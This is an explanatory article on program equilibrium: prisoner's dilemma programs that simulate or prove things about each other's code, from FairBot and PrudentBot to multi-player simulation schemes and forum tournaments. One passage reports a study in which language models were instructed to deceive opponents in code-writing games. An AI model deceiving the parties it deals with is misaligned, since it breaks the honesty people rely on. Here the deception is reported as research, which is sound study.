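Many entries simulated their opponents, and several started a timer and defected if the simulation took too long, as BudgetBot does. But the top three programs ignored their opponent's code and chose their moves at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time and scored 39 points from its 20 games. That score was partly luck, since the winner averaged about 35 points and came third when a participant ran the tournament another 100 times.

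Random programs do well against opponents that simulate them once and act on the result, because the simulated run may cooperate while the real one defects. But they are a poor reply to the ε-grounded FairBot. With the standard payoffs, a program that defects 80% of the time earns about 1.5 against it, half of what CooperateBot earns. The field contained too few programs like the FairBot for this weakness to matter.

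The program with the highest average over the 100 extra runs was a slow defector. It cooperated with CooperateBot, but against almost every other program it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent could simulate it only once within the ten-second limit. Its author reasoned that most programs that tested it would defect anyway, giving both players 1 point. If the opponent ran out of time instead, the slow defector would still get 1 point and the opponent would get 0.

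Someone who cares only about their own payoff has no reason to do this. It makes sense in a tournament with a prize for first place, because taking a point from a rival is almost as good as gaining one. A program can therefore win such a tournament without being part of any equilibrium, and an equilibrium program can lose. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses how to reward entrants in these tournaments.

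Simulation also caused programming errors. One entry crashed whenever it simulated a program that contained a simulation, because code behaved differently inside a simulation than its author had expected. Another entry, which came second in the 100 extra runs, was meant to copy its opponent after an extra check, but in the tournament it defected against everybody.

A follow-up tournament on the same forum had programs play 100 rounds against each other and let them simulate how an opponent would act in later rounds. One participant described a simple strategy that defects for good once either player has defected. In round 98 it also simulates the last two rounds, and it defects from then on if the opponent would defect in either of them or if the simulation takes too long. An opponent that plans to defect at the end therefore loses more than it gains. Because each simulation looks only at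 later rounds, the chain of simulations ends at round 100 without any random stopping. Similar programs did well in the tournament.

Manifold, a website where people bet on predictions, has hosted similar contests. In one that Filan entered, each person could submit up to three short JavaScript programs, and any program that ran too long was disqualified. Some entrants wrote fairly clever programs within the length limit. Many others submitted programs that cooperated with any program containing an agreed piece of text, which Filan thinks was better than nothing. He realised afterwards that he should have submitted two programs that cooperated only with his third, and then bet on the third to win. He doesn't mention any final scores.

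The rules in *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma* made simulation easier. Programs could have up to 300 characters, and each received both programs' source code, the history of play and a function for running simulations. The ε-grounded FairBot would fit within that limit, but it isn't clear whether anyone entered it or how well the programs that used simulation performed.

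In more recent experiments, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write Python programs for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and for a game about collecting coins on a grid. The LLMs could rewrite their programs nine times, after seeing their opponent's previous code and the results so far. Some were told only to maximise their score, some to maximise it cooperatively, and some to deceive their opponent where that helped.

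The instructions set no time limit, and the programs received their opponent's code as text to analyse. None of the programs described in the paper runs the opponent's current code. The closest is a coin-game program that contained a copy of its opponent's earlier rule for choosing moves. It used the copy to predict the opponent's reply to each move it could make, then picked the best move. The opponent's rule didn't simulate anyone, so one level of simulation was enough.

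The deceptive LLMs did little better than their opponents, and all three types scored highest against cooperative ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated how a population would develop if the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative LLMs and a population of deceptive LLMs were each stable. In the coin game, the pure score-maximisers took over. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first version and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. With ten rounds to play, a program can reward cooperation after seeing it and has less need to predict it.

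A separate experiment in the paper is closer to the original problem of two authors who can't agree on a text. Two copies of the LLM DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to use text searches and the history of play to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases.

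LLMs might also be able to predict what a program will do without running it, which would avoid the regress and take a predictable amount of time. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, even with the strategies' names hidden, but the models were significantly worse at judging programs that make random choices, as the ε-grounded FairBot does.

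## Do these programs cooperate with programs built differently?

Two ε-grounded FairBots cooperate even if their authors chose different values of ε, but both authors still had to think of using simulation. Another author might write a program that reads its opponent's code and tries to prove what the opponent will do, without ever running it. Such a program needs neither ε nor a base action. Oesterheld (2022) proves that the main programs of this type cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot, although one of them needs a small change first.

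### Cooperating only after finding a proof

The simplest of these programs is the proof-based FairBot:

```
Proof-based FairBot(opponent):
    search for a proof that the opponent cooperates
        with proof-based FairBot
    if there is one: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Vladimir Slepnev had the idea in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues developed it. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Programs can be encoded as numbers, so the axioms can also prove facts about programs. As long as the axioms prove nothing false, this FairBot cooperates only if its opponent does, so no opponent can exploit it.

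Two copies seem to face the same regress, since what each can prove about the other depends on what the other can prove about it. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen in a version of this case. Around 95% guessed that both proof searches would fail and both programs would defect.

In fact both cooperate. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic about any statement Q:

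**If the axioms prove "if Q is provable, then Q is true", then they also prove Q.**

The axioms can prove "if Q is provable, then Q is true" only if they can prove Q itself. If they could prove this for every Q, as one would expect, then by the theorem they would prove every statement, including false ones.

Let Q be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If Q is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and Q is true. This implication follows from the two programs' code, so it is provable from the axioms. By Löb's theorem, Q is then provable too, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

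The argument works for differently written versions too, even in different programming languages. But the outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. By the same argument, two CUPODs prove that both will defect, so both defect. The choice of statement to prove thus determines the outcome, as the base action did for naive simulators, for which mutual cooperation and mutual defection were otherwise both consistent.

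### Limiting the length of proofs

A program can't search through all possible proofs, because the search never ends if the proof it's looking for doesn't exist. Andrew Critch solved this problem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). His FairBot looks for a proof of up to *k* characters that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it finds none. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches, which guarantees that two FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. If *k* is too small, FairBot defects even against CooperateBot, because the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is longer than *k* characters.

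This limit corresponds to the depth limit in F_k, but reaching it is safer. F_k cooperates when it runs out of depth, so someone who knows *k* can write an opponent that exploits this. The proof-based FairBot defects when it runs out of proofs, so knowing its limit doesn't help anyone write a program that defects against it successfully. However, it also defects against cooperative programs that are too hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues give large neural networks as an example of programs we may be unable to prove anything useful about.

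The search can also take extremely long. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10^40 strings of 20 characters. However, Critch's result holds for any search order, so a program can try promising proofs first. If the first string each program tries is the right proof, two copies finish almost at once. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a version with a better search could run on an ordinary computer, but they leave this as an open problem.

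### Why the two FairBots cooperate with each other

Let G be the ε-grounded FairBot and P the proof-based one. Oesterheld's proof ignores the length limit for simplicity. It applies Löb's theorem to the statement Q, "G cooperates with P":

1. Suppose Q is provable. P is searching for exactly this proof, so it finds one and cooperates with G.
2. Suppose P cooperates with G. G either cooperates outright or runs P on G's code, gets "cooperate" back and copies it. Either way, G cooperates with P.
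3. Together, these steps show that if Q is provable, then Q is true. They rely only on the two programs' code, so the axioms can prove this too.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove Q.
5. P finds the proof and cooperates. By step 2, G cooperates as well.

G makes a random draw, so the proof of Q has to cover every possible result. This is easy because each draw makes G do one of two things, stop or simulate. P never runs G, so the axioms don't have to imply that a long chain of simulations ends.

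The pair is also an equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3. No opponent can then average more than 3 against G. An opponent of P gets 3 if it provably always cooperates. Otherwise P defects, and the opponent gets at most 1.

Small lapses in cooperation reduce an opponent's payoff much more against P than against G. With the standard payoffs and ε = 0.05, an opponent that cooperates 99% of the time gets 2.98 against G but only 0.01 against P, because there is no proof that it always cooperates. Critch and colleagues describe a less strict version of P that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. For *q* = 0.99, two copies of this version get 2.98 each.

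The five steps also work when ε is zero, so the naive simulator cooperates with P too. Against CUPOD, the outcome depends on whether ε is above zero. If a naive simulator meets CUPOD, a proof that the simulator defects would make CUPOD defect, and the simulator would copy it. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so both defect. The ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates without simulating its opponent, so no proof can show that it always defects. CUPOD therefore cooperates, and the FairBot copies it.

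A time limit can stop G and P from cooperating with each other. Suppose G defects if its simulation hasn't finished after one second, but P needs longer than that to find its proof. G then usually defects, so Q is false, and P finds no proof and defects too.

### CIMCIC and PrudentBot

CIMCIC is short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". Critch and colleagues designed it to look for a weaker statement than the proof-based FairBot does:

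```
CIMCIC(opponent):
    search for a proof that if CIMCIC cooperates with the opponent,
        the opponent cooperates with CIMCIC
    if there is one: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

An opponent can't exploit CIMCIC either, because CIMCIC cooperates only if it has proved that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Against the ε-grounded FairBot, the statement it must prove is step 2 of the proof above, with CIMCIC in place of P. This follows directly from the FairBot's code, without Löb's theorem, so both programs cooperate. CIMCIC also cooperates with copies of itself and with the proof-based FairBot.

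PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 4.

PrudentBot needs a stronger set of axioms to check the second condition. To prove that the proof-based FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that FairBot won't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom.

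The original PrudentBot never cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, because the FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the second condition, so that the opponent only has to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ (theta). The ε-grounded FairBot does so with probability 1 − ε, so it passes if

θ ≤ 1 − ε.

For ε = 0.05, the FairBot defects against DefectBot 95% of the time:

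- With θ = 0.9, it passes. The rest of the argument is the same as for the proof-based FairBot, and both programs cooperate and get 3.
- With θ = 0.99, it fails. PrudentBot defects, and the FairBot cooperates only 5% of the time. PrudentBot gets 1.15 on average and the FairBot 0.95, the same as in a game between DefectBot and the FairBot.

Lowering ε to 0.01 would let the FairBot satisfy θ = 0.99, but two such FairBots need about five times as many simulations when they meet. Lowering PrudentBot's θ instead takes less computation. This doesn't expose PrudentBot to exploitation, since it still requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. Even with θ = 0.5, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot never defects against DefectBot.

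### Which programs the theorem covers

Oesterheld proved that if ε is above 0 and at most 2/3, and θ is at most 1 − ε, then any two of the four programs cooperate with each other and form a Nash equilibrium. The exception in the note is CliqueBot, which defects against all four because none of them is a copy of it. They defect against it too, except that the ε-grounded FairBot still cooperates with probability ε.

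The table gives each program's average payoff for ε = 0.05 and θ = 0.9:

| Program | Against any of the four | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot or CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-based FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| CIMCIC | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

Replacing CliqueBot's "otherwise: defect" with the ε-grounded FairBot's rule would fix the problem. The new program would still recognise exact copies immediately, and it would also cooperate with all four programs.

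The theorem is good evidence that people with different ideas about how to cooperate can write programs that cooperate with each other, but it covers only these particular designs. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of more cautious FairBots, called WaitFairBots, which rely on stronger and stronger assumptions of consistency. They state, without giving the full proof, that any program of their proof-based type fails to cooperate with some WaitFairBots if it defects against DefectBot.

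It is also unclear whether the whole theorem holds for programs that can actually run. Critch's result covers the proof-based FairBot with a limit on proof length, and the results for CIMCIC also include such a limit. Critch and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a version of PrudentBot with limited computation exists. Barasz and colleagues had been more confident that their results would carry over to limited proof lengths.

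### Is it a mistake to cooperate with CooperateBot?

Only PrudentBot gets 4 against CooperateBot. The other three programs get 3, so they give up a point that was theirs for the taking.

Barasz and colleagues think this matters and give a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot. Nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. The example would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

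Oesterheld replies that a CooperateBot may come from the hierarchy of depth-limited programs, in which case exploiting it can backfire. Filan objects that most things in the world, such as his water bottle, aren't strategic. He adds that even in real contests, some people just write bad programs, which one would like to exploit.

The disagreement is largely about how common each kind of opponent is. Suppose the ε-grounded FairBot is modified to defect whenever it reads CooperateBot's code. It now gets 4 instead of 3 against a naive CooperateBot. It also gets 4 against a player who draws from the hierarchy with halving probabilities if that player draws CooperateBot, which happens half the time. But the next program up simulates the FairBot against CooperateBot, finds that it defects, and defects in return. The FairBot copies this defection, so the program above that usually finds a defection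 too, and so on up the hierarchy. The FairBot therefore averages about 2.52 against such a player instead of 3.

The extra line is therefore worth adding if there is more than about one naive CooperateBot for every two players who use the hierarchy. Oesterheld guesses that perhaps 30% of tournament entries do nothing useful. If all of these amounted to CooperateBots, the line would remain worthwhile until about 63% of entrants used the hierarchy.

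### Asking whether the opponent would cooperate anyway

The extra line fails to recognize a CooperateBot whose code contains an extra space. Filan would prefer a program that checks whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. If so, the program can defect without losing the opponent's cooperation.

Simulation can't easily show how an opponent would treat FairBot if FairBot defected. Running the opponent on FairBot's code shows how it treats FairBot as written. Testing a defecting FairBot requires changing that code, and the opponent may react to the edit instead of the defection. CliqueBot, for example, would defect against any edited copy of itself. Filan also considers finding where the opponent stores FairBot's simulated move in memory and overwriting it with "defect", but he calls this very hacky and doubts that it is the right test. It also wouldn't work on an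 opponent that uses proofs, since such an opponent never simulates FairBot's move.

A proof-based program could first search for a proof that "if I defect, the opponent cooperates", and defect if it finds one. This program would exploit CooperateBot. Filan expects it to cooperate with a copy of itself, because the two always make the same move, so the copy can't cooperate while the program defects.

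But the proof-based FairBot defects against the program. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program considers only provable facts about its own game with the opponent, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Once there is a proof that FairBot will cooperate, such a program can't distinguish it from CooperateBot. A program of this kind that exploits CooperateBot therefore can't provably cooperate with FairBot, so FairBot finds no proof and defects.

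The forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* tries to get around this by using two proof systems, one weaker than the other. Its program defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with itself, but it cooperates with only some FairBots.

PrudentBot avoids the problem by checking how the opponent treats a third program, DefectBot, but this has drawbacks. Its programmer has to choose suitable axioms, and Filan points out that if they are too strong, other programs may find it hard to prove anything about PrudentBot. A version that uses simulation has to repeat its test to be reliable. A commenter on LaVictoire's forum post announcing the work also objects that PrudentBot fails to punish most kinds of exploitable programs.

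Oesterheld notes that tit for tat, like these programs, doesn't exploit unconditional cooperators, and people still consider it a reasonable strategy. A player in a repeated game could test for such an opponent by defecting once, perhaps in round 20, and seeing whether the opponent retaliates. A program in a one-shot game has no spare round for this test.

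## Does random stopping work in other two-player games?

The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates when it stops and copies its opponent when it doesn't. In a game between a buyer and a seller, copying isn't even possible, because the two have different moves. Oesterheld's paper therefore generalises the program so that its author can choose both parts:

```
ε-grounded π-bot(opponent):
    with probability ε: play the base action
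    otherwise: run the opponent on the code of ε-grounded π-bot
               and play π(the action that comes back)
```

Here π (pi) is a rule that assigns a reply to each of the opponent's actions. The ε-grounded FairBot is the π-bot whose base action is "cooperate" and whose rule copies the opponent's action.

### Turning a repeated-game strategy into a program

Base actions and rules can come from strategies for repeated games, as long as the strategy looks only at the opponent's last move:

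| Repeated game | Program game |
|---|---|
| Opening move | Base action |
| Reply to the opponent's last move | Rule π |
| After each round, the game ends with probability ε | Each run stops with probability ε |
| First round | Deepest simulation |
| Last round | Actual game |

Tit for tat opens by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, so it becomes the ε-grounded FairBot.

Players in a repeated game receive a payoff in every round, while programs receive one only in the actual game. Kovarik and colleagues show why this doesn't affect average payoffs. With ε = 0.05, a repeated game reaches its third round with probability 0.95², or about 0.90. The game lasts 20 rounds on average, so each round played counts for 0.05 of the total, which gives the third round an expected weight of 0.90 × 0.05, or about 0.045. This is also the probability that the third round is the last. The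 two numbers match for every round, so a player who receives a payoff only for the last round, without knowing which round that is, expects the same payoff as one who receives the weighted payoffs from all rounds.

The match with repeated games is imperfect because two π-bots make separate random draws, so their moves can come from different "rounds". This doesn't change the average payoffs in the standard prisoner's dilemma, because each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, but it can in other games. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés. Both start at the same café, then always go where the other didn't go last time. In a repeated game, they switch together and meet every time. If they are π-bots, each one's choice depends on whether its own chain has an odd or even number of simulations, so they meet only about half the time.

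### How much an opponent can gain

Oesterheld proves that the programs "inherit properties of the underlying strategy". He and Filan discuss one such property, exploitability, which is how much more the opponent can get than the player using the strategy. Oesterheld says a strategy and its π-bot are equally exploitable.

Against a player who always defects, tit for tat gets 0 in the first round while the defector gets 4, and both get 1 in every later round. At ε = 0.05, the first round has a weight of 0.05, so tit for tat averages 0.95 and the defector averages 1.15, a gap of 0.2. The ε-grounded FairBot and DefectBot get the same payoffs when they play each other.

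The guarantee extends to other games because the opponent's program again plays each action with the same probabilities in every simulation and in the actual game. A player in a repeated game could draw each move from those probabilities. That player would face π's opening move with weight ε and π's reply to an earlier draw with weight 1 − ε, just as the opponent's program does. So a π-bot guarantees against every program whatever π guarantees against every opponent in the repeated game. This holds under the same conditions as the FairBot's guarantee.

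In some games the program is even safer than the strategy. Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors opens with rock and then copies the opponent's last move, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. In the repeated game, an opponent can win every round against this strategy by playing whatever beats their own previous move. An opposing program can't do this to the π-bot, because it can't deliberately play one move in the simulation and a different one in the actual game. It can gain at most 0.05 points on average, for example by always playing paper, which wins when the π-bot plays its base action and draws otherwise.

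A π-bot still needs a good strategy to start from. Oesterheld says there is a lot of research on strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including many tournaments, but he isn't sure how much exists for other games.

### Choosing the base action

Filan suggests a general recipe in which the programmer picks a good outcome and makes the program's part in it the base action. If the simulated opponent plays its part, the program does too. Otherwise, the program either punishes the opponent or plays something acceptable whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, both options mean defecting, but in other games punishing the opponent can lower the program's own payoff.

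Oesterheld's third possibility is to be slightly more cooperative than the opponent was, in the hope of reaching full cooperation step by step. He gives no numbers, but suppose each player can give the other between 0 and 10 units. If both start at 0 and then give one unit more than the other gave last time, up to 10, they reach 10 in the eleventh round of a repeated game and stay there.

As π-bots, they don't always get that far. The deepest run gives 0, the run above it gives 1, and so on, so the actual gift equals the number of simulations in the chain, up to 10. For ε = 0.05, the average gift is

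0.95 + 0.95² + ... + 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 7.6.

The gift is 10 in about 60% of games and 0 in 5%. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises the average to about 9.5 but makes the chains much longer. If the base action is changed to 10, both players give 10 in every game, however long the chain is.

Starting low gives away less to a player who never gives anything. Such a player receives 0.95 units on average if the base action is 0, and 1.45 if it is 10. But this saving of half a unit is small compared with the 2.4 units by which two cautious programs fall short of 10. A cautious opening move that helps build trust in a repeated game may therefore be a poor base action, because the programs may stop before trust has built up, and there is no later round in which to benefit from it.

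Giving one more unit than the opponent is useful when the two programs have different base actions. If one base action is 10 and the other is 0, and both programs copy each other, the average gifts are about 5.1 and 4.9. If both give one more, the averages are about 8.9 and 8.7. Filan wonders whether cooperating outright more often would have the same effect. Oesterheld isn't sure how the two compare, but expects that punishment is enough to describe which equilibria exist, while a program meant to be robust would sometimes lean towards cooperation.

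That generosity can be exploited. Suppose a unit is worth 1 point to the player who keeps it and 3 to the player who receives it. Two programs with a base action of 10 give each other 10 units, but either player could switch to a program that always gives 9. The other would still give 10, so the switch gains 1 point and the pair isn't an equilibrium. Copying exactly avoids this, because a player who holds back a unit then loses 2.85 points and saves only 1. A compromise is to go halfway from the opponent's gift to 10, answering 9 with 9.5. Holding back a unit then loses about 1.43 points, which is still more than it saves. But this program gives more than 5 units on average to someone who gives nothing.

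### What one simulated move leaves out

One simulation returns one move, so π can't use anything that happened earlier. This rules out grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the opponent defects once and then defecting forever. A π-bot that gets "cooperate" back has no record of a defection further down the chain.

The FairBot's milder punishment isn't always enough to sustain cooperation. For example, if a player gets 7 instead of 4 for defecting against a cooperator, no ε makes two FairBots an equilibrium. In the repeated game with ε = 0.05, grim trigger still keeps both players cooperating. A player who defects against it gains 4 but then loses 2 in every later round, of which there are 19 on average. Against tit for tat, a player who defects once gains 4 and loses only 3 in the next round, if there is one, and so comes out ahead.

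The π-bot can't use win-stay, lose-shift for a different reason, as Filan and Oesterheld agree. A player using this strategy repeats their own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected. The right reply therefore depends on both players' last moves, but the simulation gives π only the opponent's. The program could simulate itself as well, but then each run that didn't stop would start two more. Cooper and colleagues add that π-bots can't reach all the equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, even with two players, and design programs that can look further back.

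### Simulating both players together

An outside device can supply the missing history. Kovarik and colleagues call their version recursive joint simulation. The device has access to both agents and runs them like this:

```
JointSimulation(agent 1, agent 2):
    with probability 1%: start with an empty history
    otherwise: run JointSimulation(agent 1, agent 2)
               and take the history it returns
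    show the history to both agents and ask each for an action
    add the two actions to the history and return it
```

The deepest pair of agents acts first, without seeing anything. The next pair up sees what the deepest pair did, the pair above that sees both earlier rounds, and so on up to the real agents, whose actions alone determine the payoffs. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to a repeated game that ends with probability 1% after each round, so any pair of strategies earns the same on average in both. The two agents act on the same history, unlike the π-bots, so the two friends would meet at the café every time.

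Grim trigger now works. Suppose an agent that has seen only cooperation considers defecting. It has a 1% chance of being the real agent, however many simulations it has seen below it. With the standard payoffs, defecting gains it 1 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above see the defection and defect too, so its real counterpart gets 1 instead of 3. Defecting therefore has an expected gain of 0.01 and an expected loss of 1.98. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 7, the expected gain rises to 0.04, and cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as the device blocks each simulation with probability at most 1/3.

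Philosophers disagree about how an agent in this situation should assign probabilities to its own position. The main approaches mostly give the same answer here, because the agent knows how many simulations it has seen when it acts, and at most one pair in each chain has seen exactly that many.

Because of the equivalence, the folk theorem for repeated games also applies. If the device refuses rarely enough, agents can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the minimax payoff. Some of these payoffs are unfair, as in an arrangement Kovarik and colleagues mention where one agent has to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. With the standard payoffs and a 1% chance of refusal, that agent averages about 2.69 and the other about 3.10. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium.

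Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to make everyone better off in practice, because people would have to agree to use it. The need for agreement is a good reason to think nobody would end up worse off than without the device. It does little to prevent lopsided deals, since an agent's owner would still prefer a payoff of 2.69 to the 1 from mutual defection.

A limit on the number of simulations makes cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose the device can run at most three and starts each with probability 80%. About half the time it runs all three, and the real agents then know they are real, so they defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation unravels as it does between depth-limited programs. An uncertain end without a fixed limit doesn't cause this problem, even if the chance of stopping changes along the way. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a human overseer who has to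 pull a lever for each simulation and eventually loses patience.

The device also requires much more trust than a program game. Two π-bots each run their own simulations, and their programmers only need to exchange code. Joint simulation needs someone who can run both agents and can be trusted to show them the same results and not reveal which run is real. In an example by Kovarik and colleagues, Alice and Bob each want to donate more to a charity if the other does too. They authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 for each of them, and each gives her a program that turns a list of earlier donations into a new one. Cecile runs the simulations and pays out what the top-level programs choose. If her computer is secure, the programs can't tell which run is real, because they receive only the list.

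If the programs had to make the payments from their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' online systems for the simulations. Kovarik and colleagues expect this to get sharply harder the more an agent interacts with the outside world. They suggest that the players might instead use cryptography to run the simulation jointly without Cecile, so that nobody learns anything if one of them cheats. Cooper and colleagues describe their own programs as a decentralised version of the device, which works if all the programs receive the same random numbers.

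## Can a program simulate several opponents and still halt?

The π-bots described so far have one opponent each. With three players, the obvious extension of the ε-grounded FairBot is to run both opponents and cooperate only if both cooperate:

```
BranchingFairBot(two opponents):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: simulate both opponents' moves in this game
               if both cooperate: cooperate
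               otherwise: defect
```

Three copies of BranchingFairBot almost never finish. A FairBot that doesn't stop at random starts one simulation, so its simulations form a chain, and a single random stop ends the chain. A BranchingFairBot that doesn't stop at random starts two, and each of those can start two more, so a random stop ends only one branch. With ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 simulations on average, so new branches appear faster than old ones end, and the tenth level contains about 613 simulations on average.

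Let *f* be the probability that a run halts. It either stops at once or starts two simulations that both have to halt, so

*f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*².

This equation has two solutions, *f* = 1 and *f* = ε/(1 − ε). For any ε below 1/2, the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε), is the right one. For example, when ε = 0.05, the probability that a tree ends without any simulation is 0.05. The probability that it ends within one level is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05², or about 0.0524, and within two levels it is about 0.0526. Further levels add almost nothing, and the total never exceeds 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. Each of the three players' moves needs its own tree, so at this ε all three programs halt in only about one game in 6,900.

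Cooper and colleagues prove that whenever each run starts more than one simulation on average, the probability of halting is below 1. A run fails to halt if any of its simulations fails to halt. Suppose each simulation has a small chance *h* of never halting. A run that starts 1.9 simulations on average then has about a 1.9*h* chance of never halting, so the risk grows from one level to the next instead of shrinking to zero. Even if the average is exactly 1, the expected running time is infinite.

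### When one simulation is enough

Some three-player games don't require a program to check both opponents. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives 1 point to every player, including themselves, and a player who defects keeps 2 points. Everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect. A lone defector gets 4, and the others get 2 each.

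No value of ε makes BranchingFairBot work well here. DefectBot earns 2 + 2ε against two copies of it, so cooperation can be an equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/2. But the copies halt with probability 1 only if ε is at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2 they meet both conditions, but their expected running time is infinite.

A program can instead choose one of the other two players at random, simulate that player and copy the result. Each run then starts at most one simulation, so three copies of the program halt with probability 1, and they all cooperate.

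Suppose player 1 switches to a program that defects with probability *q*, and let *p* be the probability that each of the others then defects. Player 2 simulates player 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2 and player 3 with the same probability. Player 3 is in the same position as player 2, so

*p* = (1 − ε)*q*/2 + (1 − ε)*p*/2, which gives *p* = *q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Player 1 gains 1 point by defecting and loses 1 point for each of the others who defects. The average gain is *q* − 2*p*, which is zero or negative as long as

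ε ≤ 1/3.

For ε = 0.05, DefectBot earns about 2.19 instead of 3. Cooper and colleagues add that the programs could form a ring, in which each player simulates the next and the last simulates the first. By a similar calculation, the ring allows ε up to about 0.38.

In both arrangements, a player may defect because of a defection two or three simulations away, without knowing who started it. The player doesn't need to know in this game, because defecting is the only punishment and it hurts everyone equally.

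### When the punisher has to know who defected first

Cooper and colleagues then describe a game in which a program does have to know. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can leave the others alone, or punish one of them by transferring 3 of that player's points to the other. Player 1's choice never affects its own payoff.

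If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects, the result depends on how the others respond:

| Player 3 | Player 1 | Payoffs (players 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Does nothing | 3, 11, 3 |
| Cooperates | Punishes player 2 | 3, 8, 6 |
| Defects | Does nothing | 0, 8, 8 |
| Defects | Punishes player 2 | 0, 5, 11 |
| Defects | Punishes player 3 | 0, 11, 5 |

Player 2 gains 5 points by defecting and loses 3 for each punishment, so player 2 ends up worse off only if player 3 defects in return and player 1 also punishes it. If player 1 punishes player 3 by mistake, player 2 gets 11 points, the same as if nobody had responded.

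Now suppose each program can run only one simulation, and player 1 chooses at random whom to simulate. Player 2 always defects, and player 3 simulates player 2 and defects in return. If player 1 simulates player 2, it finds a defection and punishes the right player. If it simulates player 3, it also finds a defection, but one simulated move doesn't show whether player 3 was retaliating. With ε = 0.05, a player 1 that punishes whoever it finds defecting punishes player 2 in 47.5% of games and player 3 in about 45%, and the two nearly cancel out. Player 2 averages about 8.1, well above the 6 it would get by cooperating.

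If player 1 watched only player 2, that would deter player 2 from defecting, but player 3 could then gain by defecting. Player 2 would defect in response. Player 1 would see only player 2's defection, so it would take 3 points from player 2 and give them to player 3. Player 3 would average almost 10.9 points.

Cooper and colleagues show that no way of dividing player 1's attention between player 2 and player 3 deters both. To deter player 2, the probability of watching player 2 would have to exceed the probability of watching player 3 by at least two thirds, and deterring player 3 would require the reverse. Having player 1 punish the player it didn't find defecting leads to a similar contradiction. Player 1 needs a record of what both players did, and in what order.

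### Making all the simulations stop together

BranchingFairBot fails because each branch of its tree waits for its own random stop. Cooper and colleagues' solution is to make every branch stop at the same point. To do this, they use the shared random sequence described earlier, which consists of numbers between 0 and 1. They call their program the correlated ε-grounded π-bot, here shortened to correlated π-bot:

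```
Correlated π-bot(all programs, shared sequence):
    T = how many numbers come before the first one below ε
    for t = 1 to T:
        copy the sequence without its first T + 1 − t numbers
        run every player's program on this copy
        record their actions as round t
    play what the strategy π prescribes after rounds 1 to T
```

*T* is the program's time step. If the first number is below ε, *T* is 0, and the program plays its opening move without simulating anyone. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on shortened copies of the sequence. These copies have fewer numbers left before the stop, so every simulated program has a smaller *T* than the program simulating it.

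In one example of the punishment game, ε = 0.05 and the shared sequence begins 0.71, 0.38, 0.02. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.05, so *T* = 2. Players 1 and 3 use correlated π-bots, and Player 2 uses DefectBot. Player 3 cooperates until someone defects and then defects. Player 1 does nothing until someone defects and then always punishes the first defector.

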